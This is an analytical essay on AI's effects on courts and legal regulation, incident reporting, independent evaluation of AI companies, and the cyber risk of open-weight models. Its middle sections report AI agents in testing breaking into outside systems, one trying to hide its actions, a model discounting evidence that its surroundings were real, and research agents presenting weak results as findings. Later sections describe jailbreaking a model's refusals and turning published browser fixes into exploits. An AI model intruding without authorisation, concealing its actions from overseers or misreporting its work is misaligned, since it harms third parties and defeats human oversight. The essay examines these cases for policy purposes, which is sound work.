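Total civil filings in the federal courts rose only about 3%, so the flood that Arbel predicted has not reached those courts as a whole. The strain comes from self-represented cases, which need more of a judge's attention. Shah and Levy counted the docket entries (motions, responses, orders and hearings) in the first 180 days of these cases. By mid-2025, the total per court was 158% above its average before AI, and the cases were not ending any faster.

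State courts handle over 90% of American civil cases, and their situation is harder to measure. A Stanford study found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of 2026 civil suits, excluding debt collection, in two California counties (KQED, *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*). At a conference in April, a speaker who runs a legal-AI company said that eight in ten state court hearings are delayed (Saxena, 2026, *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*), though delays were common before chatbots.

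### Invented citations and new court rules

Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, and both lawyers and laypeople have cited them in court filings. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a New York case from June 2023 in which a lawyer had relied on decisions invented by ChatGPT. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases worldwide, 1,492 of them in the United States. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Courts have become more alert to the problem, which probably explains some of the growth, but the database omits inventions that nobody noticed.

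Penalties are rising from a low base. ComplexDiscovery put the total at about $145,000 for the first quarter of 2026, nearly all of it in March. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a case in which a court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 to the other side and recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise.

Courts and bar associations in 38 states have issued policies or guidance on AI, according to the R Street Institute, but they disagree about what to require. The federal court for northern Texas requires filings written with AI's help to disclose this on the first page, while New York's state courts discourage such disclosure rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a state rule that requires filers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist.

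Some judges have gone further and limited who may file. In November 2026 a Florida appeals court barred a disbarred lawyer from filing his own documents in his case after he had "flooded" a trial court with filings, many of them AI-generated (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). That seems fair for one person with a record of abuse, but as a general policy it would shut out people who have no other way to be heard.

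### Utah and Arizona relax their rules

Curl and colleagues survey many reforms without committing to any one. Judges could appoint officials to supervise discovery, or neutral experts so that the two sides don't hire rival ones. Legislatures could add judges, perhaps paying for them with a tax on investors who fund lawsuits. States could license a new kind of adviser with less training than a lawyer, as seven already do. They could also let anyone, including an AI company, provide any legal service except representing clients in court, while still restricting who can use the title "lawyer".

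Utah and Arizona have made some of the boldest changes. Utah's Supreme Court created a regulatory sandbox, a trial scheme that exempts approved organisations from certain rules while a regulator monitors the results. Arizona abolished its limits on who may own a law firm or share its fees.

| | Utah | Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised organisations, 2022 | 39 | 19 |
| Authorised organisations, 2025 | 11 | 136 |

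The results in Utah were good. The *Utah Sandbox Evaluation* by IAALS, a legal research institute, reports more than 76,000 services and 14 complaints by January 2024. Nine of the complaints, or about one for every 8,400 services, involved a defined harm to a consumer. Three audits of service quality found no substantial harm. IAALS estimates that each dollar invested produced $1.17 to $1.71 in social value over the first three years.

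However, complaints are a poor measure of harm. Curl and colleagues themselves point out that clients can rarely judge legal work even in hindsight, so a client who got bad advice may never know to complain. The audits are better evidence, but IAALS also designed the model that Utah based its sandbox on. Lawyers remained involved in most of the services, and the court approved none of the proposals in its most innovative category. The sandbox therefore provides little evidence about chatbots that advise people on their own.

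Lawyers and business groups asked the supreme courts of Arizona and Utah to limit the schemes. Arizona's court refused, while Utah's raised the entry requirements for its programme and began charging fees, partly because the programme was understaffed and relied on volunteers.

### Whether to ban legal advice from AI

One lawsuit shows what a ban might prevent. Nippon Life is suing OpenAI for practising law without a licence, under an Illinois statute from the mid-1800s. The insurer says a woman who settled a disability claim in 2024 later wanted to reopen it, and that she turned to ChatGPT after her lawyer told her she had signed away that right (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). The case was still pending in October.

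Supporters of a ban can say that the lawyer in this story did his job by telling a client to stop. A court can fine or disbar a lawyer who gives reckless advice, but a chatbot has no licence to lose, and its user may discover its mistakes only after missing a deadline. The opposing party also has a right to due process, which includes not having to pay repeatedly to answer baseless claims.

Opponents reply that most people who ask a chatbot for legal help don't have a good lawyer as an alternative. A debtor who never responds to a lawsuit loses by default, so even mediocre help may be an improvement. They also note that lawyers have a financial interest in rules that keep out competitors.

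Opponents of a ban have the better case for debt and other simple disputes. A ban would also deter careful providers such as the non-profit Upsolve, which would test its tool and limit it to one form but has reason to fear a lawsuit. Meanwhile, millions of people can already ask a general chatbot the same question. The case against a ban is weaker for immigration or child custody, where a mistake can separate a family. Some states have chosen a narrower protection. A ban on misrepresentation about licensed professional services is a common theme in 12 new state laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

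### Telling an essential safeguard from a habit

One way to tell whether a rule is essential is to ask whether it targets the harm itself or something that used to go along with it. The requirement to cite real cases is essential, because a judge who relies on an invented case may decide wrongly, whether a person or an AI invented it. A duty to disclose the use of AI is less clearly essential, since it covers harmless filings and misses fabrications by people. Texas and New York have opposite policies, so researchers could compare how many false citations reach their judges.

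Other rules exist because legal work was expensive. Abramowicz (2026) argues that courts already tacitly weigh costs when they decide cases without a trial. If they did so openly, they could let more cases go to trial as lawyers' work became cheaper. The difficulty of writing a complaint was a similar hidden safeguard. It kept out many weak claims, but also good claims by people who couldn't write one. A quick early review by a court officer could screen out weak claims more fairly.

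In England and Wales, the law reserves a short list of tasks, such as conducting litigation, for authorised professionals, but anyone may give legal advice except in a few areas, such as immigration. The courts there still function, so a lawyers' monopoly on advice can hardly be essential to a fair legal system.

The strongest test would be a randomized trial in which a court offers some debt defendants a supervised AI tool and others only the usual form, then compares how many in each group respond, win or end up worse off. Stanford HAI describes a proposal for independent testing of legal AI, focused on areas such as bankruptcy and child custody, where people are most likely to turn to ordinary chatbots.

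Some safeguards are matters of principle that experiments cannot settle. Curl and colleagues want human judges to keep deciding cases, and they call this a moral position. But keeping the current rules does not guarantee that judges will. Some state courts, overwhelmed by debt cases, already delegate decisions to assistants or run "judgeless courtrooms", giving up much of a court's purpose.

### How long reform takes

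| Reform | Proposed | Took effect | Position since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside ownership of English law firms | December 2004 | October 2011 | Permanent |
| Utah's sandbox | 2019 | August 2020 | Narrowed; expires in 2027 |

Utah acted within about a year because its Supreme Court could change the rules on its own. England needed an act of Parliament and then new regulators. Adding federal judges is harder still, because only Congress can do it. Scholars were already calling for more in 1979, and in December 2024 President Biden vetoed a bill that would have added 66 judgeships.

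Litigants adopted AI much faster than courts did. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by the summer of 2025 people without lawyers were filing 22% of federal civil cases. The slow adoption that the "normal technology" thesis expects applies to organisations, and individuals can act without one. Courts can close some of the gap with changes they control, such as checking citations and removing jargon like "laches" from debt forms, and they should not wait for Congress to add judges.

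## Incident reports and outside reviews as ways to reduce uncertainty

Researchers can count AI-invented citations in lawsuits because court filings are public. Most of AI companies' test results and security failures are not public, although governments need to know about them to choose between resilience and restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in itself.

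### Rules whose purpose is to produce evidence

In their 2025 Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor think experts will not agree about AI's risks, because the two camps' assumptions differ too deeply for evidence to settle everything. But some of the uncertainty exists because nobody has collected the facts. For example, researchers know very little about how attackers use AI. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, draws on news stories, so its contents depend on what journalists find newsworthy.

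The essay recommends that governments

- fund more research on risks, especially on questions beyond what a model can do in a laboratory, and encourage researchers who disagree to run studies together;
- monitor how people use AI and how it fails, with legal requirements where necessary;
- tell researchers which evidence would be useful, such as evidence of marginal risk (how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do);
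- consider, for every AI policy, whether it makes evidence easier or harder to gather.

Most of the evidence-seeking policies concern monitoring. Adverse event reporting requires a company to tell an authority when its product causes harm, as drug manufacturers already must. Whistleblower protection stops employers from punishing staff who report a danger. A safe harbour protects researchers from being sued or losing their accounts for testing a product in good faith. Without one, someone who shows that a chatbot gives dangerous advice may have broken its terms of use.

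These policies work best together because a reporting requirement uncovers only the problems that a company knows about and admits to. Staff can reveal problems the company conceals, and outside researchers can find ones it missed.

### How the testing incidents became public

In 2026, AI models that companies were testing for hacking ability broke into real companies' systems. The public learned about these incidents slowly and in pieces.

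The largest known case was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July. At first people believed one or two agents had carried it out, and the true scale took about six weeks to come out. An outside review published on 26 August found that about 700 agents attacked over six days and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

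Two people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, did the review with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. According to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. If all three had spent six eight-hour days only reading, they would have had about seven seconds for each message or file, so they presumably relied on samples and searches. OpenAI published its own report the same day, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the company had still not disclosed everything.

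According to the news site The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to have much more access, so that they can run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A narrower first investigation could give the public the basic facts sooner.

Anthropic scanned about 141,000 old test transcripts and found three cases in which a model had broken into somebody else's systems. It disclosed them on 30 July. The scan missed a fourth break-in, which had happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The company disclosed it on 9 September.

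Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. A search that caught only half of such incidents would have had a one in sixteen chance of finding all four. That is fairly reassuring, though Anthropic already knew what those four looked like and may have designed the search with them in mind.

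All four took place in tests built by the same outside supplier. Any other laboratory using that supplier would have wanted to know this immediately.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. It told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later backed away from this claim. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the letter in a list of complaints about the company, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled it better. By September Anthropic had judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, although it found no attempt at concealment. The first account was not false, since a misconfiguration did connect the models to the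 internet, but it gave the part of the truth that was most favourable to the product.

Other incidents became public in different ways. Britain's AI Security Institute reported one that occurred in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September that Meta and Google had also confirmed incidents. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) mentions an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software repository RubyGems that happened before the one on Hugging Face but only became public in September.

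### What California and the EU require companies to report

Two reporting duties for advanced AI models were already in force. One comes from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The other comes from the EU's AI Act and has applied since August 2025 to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice specifies the deadlines for the EU reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta has refused.

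| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What companies must report | Death or injury after a theft of model weights or a loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
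| To whom | State Office of Emergency Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |
| What the public sees | An anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 | Nothing routinely |
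| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it excludes smaller models however capable they are.

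Anthropic's four incidents probably fell outside California's reporting duty, since there is no sign that they hurt anyone or caused damage on that scale, and the company found no concealment. The Hugging Face attack is less clear because an OpenAI agent tried to hide what it had done. OpenAI would have had to report it if the deception was meant to evade the company's own controls and materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, and lawyers could dispute both points.

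The EU's duty fits better because the code has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches that involve a company's model. But the Act covers models on the European market, and companies were testing some of these models before release. The Commission also had no power to fine developers of such models until August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. Both authorities keep individual reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a company filed one unless somebody reveals it.

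Both laws mainly address harm that has already happened, but the testing incidents were closer to near misses. Aviation has a better system for near misses. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and other aviation staff about mistakes that could have caused an accident, and it publishes them without names. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A similar scheme for AI would have covered all the 2026 incidents, and other laboratories could have checked their own tests within days.

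A lower threshold would also bring in more reports, which someone would have to read. Open-source maintainers have already received reports faster than they could deal with them. It would help to limit reporting to cases where an AI model enters a third party's system without authorisation, whether or not it does damage.

Progress on the other evidence-seeking policies has been mixed. SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risks when they report a danger, and the EU extended its whistleblower rules to the AI Act in August 2026. Neither law gives outside researchers a safe harbour.

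### What METR could see at Anthropic

An incident report describes one event. To find out whether a company's overall safety argument is sound, somebody has to review the argument and the evidence behind it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes such an argument about misalignment. It claims, among other things, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm. It also lists limitations; for example, models may realise they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

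METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made some small changes after the company's comments.

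The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. They believed this mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and gave much less weight to the alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

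If a company can show that risk is low because its models are well aligned, it can reuse much of that argument for the next model, whereas an argument that the models are too weak to do much harm becomes less convincing with each release.

Anthropic has since given METR more access. From 15 October, six METR staff could use the company's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, with company hardware and desks, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic also gave up its veto over publication of METR's risk analysis, but it can still redact non-public information and has done so heavily.

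METR published two reviews based on wide access on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. That is a real danger for anyone who worries about a race, but a company would give the same reason to protect its trade secrets, and readers cannot tell which motive led to the redactions.

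Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot tell its supervisor to leave.

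METR's conduct partly answers Gyges's criticism. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it has kept publishing unwelcome findings. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority over Anthropic, and only a law could change that. An evaluator that Anthropic can dismiss is most useful when Anthropic already wants to hear bad news.

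The US government, which does have authority, tells the public much less. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which officials get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In early November the Trump administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). There are good reasons to keep some test questions secret, especially those about weapons, but there is less reason to hide the procedure or the kind of result that would make officials object. METR also relies on some evidence that readers can't see, but it tells them when a conclusion depends on it.

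### CRUX and open-ended research

Kapoor and Narayanan also gather evidence themselves. Many forecasts of explosive AI progress assume that AI will automate AI research. Most tests of this ability use tasks that a computer can score, such as training a small model faster, and agents have become very good at those. CRUX, a project the two run with researchers from several other institutions, sets longer and messier tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes its first experiment, in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. The agent needed one human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials.

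Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, dated 10 August, went on to test research:

1. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public, so an agent could not look up the findings.
2. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, further computing for experiments and full access to the web.
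3. The researchers who had written the original papers graded the results as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They tested their ideas on very small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats instead of changing the study. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's Codex software, attempted one of the questions and failed in nearly all the same ways.

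Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan also have a well-known thesis that the result supports. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the first two problems and have published the reviews, and the logs for the paper that is now public, so others can check their judgement. It is also unclear how a person would have done. The original researchers had worked on their questions for months, and few of them would expect to write a good conference paper in six days. But the agents stopped early, which a lack of time can't explain.

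The result describes models from the middle of 2026, and companies have released stronger ones since. In November Kapoor and colleagues said they would repeat the tests regularly, which they will have to do for the finding to stay useful. Anyone can inspect most of the CRUX evidence, but it covers only two questions and a publicly available model. METR can watch AI speed up real research inside a leading company, but has to leave out much of what it sees.

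### When asking for evidence becomes a way to delay

Tobacco companies spent years calling for more research on whether smoking caused cancer. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that AI companies could use the same tactic, since any restriction looks premature if the standard of proof is high enough. But they also want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor propose.

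Evidence-seeking policies are a good reply to the charge of delay because a government can adopt them before anyone has proved harm. Kapoor and Narayanan don't always wait for certainty. In September they called for urgent action on cyberattacks by AI agents, though they said they could not yet be sure that attackers had gained the advantage. They also admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they want the law to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do.

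The charge is stronger when a company holds the evidence. Critics may never be able to meet Narayanan and Kapoor's burden of proof if the evidence is in Anthropic's or OpenAI's files and the company decides what to redact. Governments could correct this by requiring companies to show a regulator all the evidence and by counting any gaps against them.

Evidence can also arrive too late, as it would if the first warning were an incident report about a contagious engineered virus. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that dangerous behaviour tends to become visible while it is still fairly harmless. They point out that the agents in the 2026 incidents were far from causing serious harm, were bad at hiding their traces and provoked a fierce public reaction. This is a reasonable reading of the known cases, but an agent that hid its traces well would not be among them, and one of Anthropic's incidents went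 unnoticed for seven months without any attempt to hide it.

Some people who expect superintelligence soon agree about the value of reporting. In November 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates AI research. The article endorses transparency, auditing and reporting, and both groups want governments to watch for a secret burst of AI-driven progress.

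Each side has given some idea of what would change its mind. The 2025 Knight Institute essay opposes restricting AI that finds software flaws "unless this offense-defense balance changes", so evidence that the balance was shifting toward attackers would count against that position. Kapoor and colleagues also treat success at open-ended research as a possible early warning that AI is starting to improve itself. It would be easier to hold them to this if they said in advance what score on which tasks would make them support stronger measures. The *AI 2027* forecasters watch how quickly AI takes over programming and research. In 2025, their lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, pushed back his expected dates when progress was slower than the scenario had assumed. METR's view that the risk is low depends mostly on the limits of Anthropic's current models, so it could change with the next model.

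## Open-weight models and the case for wide access

If Anthropic decides one of its models is too dangerous, it can restrict the model or switch it off. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model, because everyone who has downloaded it has a working copy. Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to promote competition through open releases, although they accept that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Open releases could also help ordinary criminals, and the releases of 2026 provide much better evidence about that danger.

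### What defenders gain

A hospital that downloads a model can run it on its own computers, adapt it to its own systems and keep patients' data on site. It has to pay for the computing but doesn't need anyone's permission. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute, adds that the developer can't later change or withdraw the model. That would have helped users in June, when Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5.

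Open models are also cheap. UK AISI tests models on a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps. One long run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with V4 Pro from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. At these prices, which attackers also pay, a small utility with $1,000 for testing could afford 11 runs with Opus 4.6 or about 840 with V4 Pro, the weakest of the three models.

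When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company fended them off partly with open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). In the same article, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI called this overstated, saying that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own engineers, so its success is little evidence of what a hospital could do with the same model.

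Wide access could also prevent many organisations from sharing one model's flaws. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use one AI model, and each model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. On average, 50 hospitals are exposed, however many models are in use. But if they all use the same model, there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 are exposed at once. If they divide evenly among ten models with independent flaws, that chance falls to about one in ten trillion.

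Real models are not fully independent of one another. In 2023 the computer scientist Andy Zou and colleagues found that strings of text designed to defeat the safeguards of open models often worked on closed ones too. Thousands of products may also build on the same free model, and its developer cannot fix their copies. Several competing closed models would give some of the same protection, so the argument for having many independent models supports competition more than it supports open weights.

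### What GLM-5.3 can do

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but at first gave it only to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Two weeks later it published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). The model has the same base as GLM-5.2, released in June, and all its gains came from further training. Z.ai admits in its model description, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected".

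Independent testers agree that the jump was large. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). GLM-5.3 completed three of the security firm Irregular's 13 multi-stage simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos.

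GLM-5.3 had weak safeguards and refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its refusals between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing product, but Irregular's result supports theirs. Stronger refusals would not have helped for long. UK AISI explains that people with the weights can often undo refusal training easily, and that monitoring, filters and bans work only while the developer controls access.

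The most worrying experiment concerned the patch gap, the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's source code but not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaws being fixed and built a web page that could read a file from any visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Computing cost about $1,000 per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

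An unskilled criminal could not simply have copied this for $1,000, because the researchers spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including setting up a realistic test environment. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome and failed. The experiment also helped defenders, because the attacks on the most recent Firefox versions relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it.

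Z.ai used GLM-5.3 to search 269 software projects and found 2,436 flaws, some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). These figures come from the company and count flaws found rather than flaws fixed. Project Glasswing found far more flaws than were fixed. Z.ai also offers other developers a scanning service built on the model.

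None of these assessments documents a criminal attack with GLM-5.3. That is only mildly reassuring, because criminals who run the model on their own machines leave no records with Z.ai. Public evidence on biology is also scarce. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but this finding does not show how much the model's answers would help someone in a laboratory.

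### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Researchers measure the lag by giving open and closed models the same tests, finding the closed model whose score an open model matches, and counting the months between their releases. UK AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. GLM-5.2 lagged by four months on the short tasks and nearly seven on the networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the organisation's estimates, most of which use an index that combines many tests.

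| Source | Published | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Cyber (GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro) | 4–7 |
| CAISI | September 2026 | Cyber (GLM-5.3) | 4 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning | 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 |

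How far behind an open-weight model appears depends on the tests used. CAISI (2026) put V4 Pro eight months behind in general ability, while UK AISI put it five months behind on short cyber tasks. For GLM-5.3, CAISI's estimate implies that it matched the closed models of about April 2026, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it level with those of January or February. Mythos Preview, which brought the biggest recent jump in hacking ability, appeared between those dates, so the two estimates seem to conflict on whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with it.

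Several biases affect these figures. Closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores, according to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), so tests may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* notes that the first model to cross a threshold has often been lucky, which favours closed models if researchers test more of them. UK AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open models. The lag can also be measured only for closed models that open ones have already matched, so a jump like Mythos Preview's does not show up until an open model matches it.

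UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks for most of 2025, so the lag on those tasks has probably shrunk. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of a few months at most was a little low for hacking but about right in general. If Anthropic's own tests are right, Z.ai nearly matched Mythos in August, sooner than Anthropic had expected in June. Z.ai then made its model freely available.

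### The marginal-risk test

Almost any useful tool helps some criminals. The marginal-risk test therefore looks only at the danger a release adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, including Narayanan, set it out in 2024 as six questions. For GLM-5.3 and attacks on browsers, the answers look roughly like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the threat? | Criminals break into the computers of people who visit a web page |
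| How large is the risk without the open model? | Experts could already do this, but it took them a long time |
| What defences exist? | Protections inside the browser and weekly updates |
| What does the model add? | It does most of the expert's work, cheaply and without refusing |
| How easily can defenders respond? | Mozilla can hide fixes until release and ship them sooner |
| What is uncertain? | Whether it works on Chrome, and how many criminals will try |

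The result depends heavily on which models one compares GLM-5.3 with. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) had reported tests of Kimi K3, the new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 41 known flaws in Chrome's code. Neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 produced a full attack on any of them, while leading American models averaged 20. Compared with what anyone could download that month, GLM-5.3 added a lot. Compared with Mythos it added little ability, but Anthropic chose who could use Mythos, while anyone can use GLM-5.3. By November people could also download Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, so removing GLM-5.3 from the internet would then have achieved much less.

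A test that compares each new model only with the best one already available allows large increases in capability over many releases. Suppose each new model may score up to five points higher than that on a measure of hacking ability. After ten releases, the score could rise by 50 points, although no single release added much. Regulators could avoid this by comparing each model with those available on a fixed date, or with the attacks that current defences can stop.

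Moonshot applied something like a marginal-risk test to K3.1 Pro. It removed hacking-related material from the training data and said it did not want its open models to extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). If the frontier includes only open models and every developer follows the rule, open models will stop getting better at hacking. If it also includes closed models, open models can keep getting better for as long as closed ones do.

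Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company's own scores on exploiting real flaws were 33.3% for K3, 90.5% for an unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro and 81% for the version it released. The filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of the gain over K3. Moonshot published the weights in early November (TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026)).

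Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 Knight Institute essay counts the removal of dual-use abilities as a form of nonproliferation, and argues that such measures weaken resilience in the long run, with limited exceptions. Moonshot's filter does remove some abilities that defenders could use. But removing data from training has a major advantage for an open model, because nobody can restore the missing ability by undoing the model's refusals. They would have to train it in. That seems worth a modest loss to defenders, particularly in biology, where fewer people need the most dangerous knowledge.

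### Whether restriction has had any effect

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation is infeasible to enforce. American controls on chips are the best test of that claim, because they have been in force since 2022. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site in Horinger, had only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more electricity for the same work. This comparison covers only two sites, and Huawei might have trailed Nvidia without any controls, but it is hard to believe that the controls made no difference.

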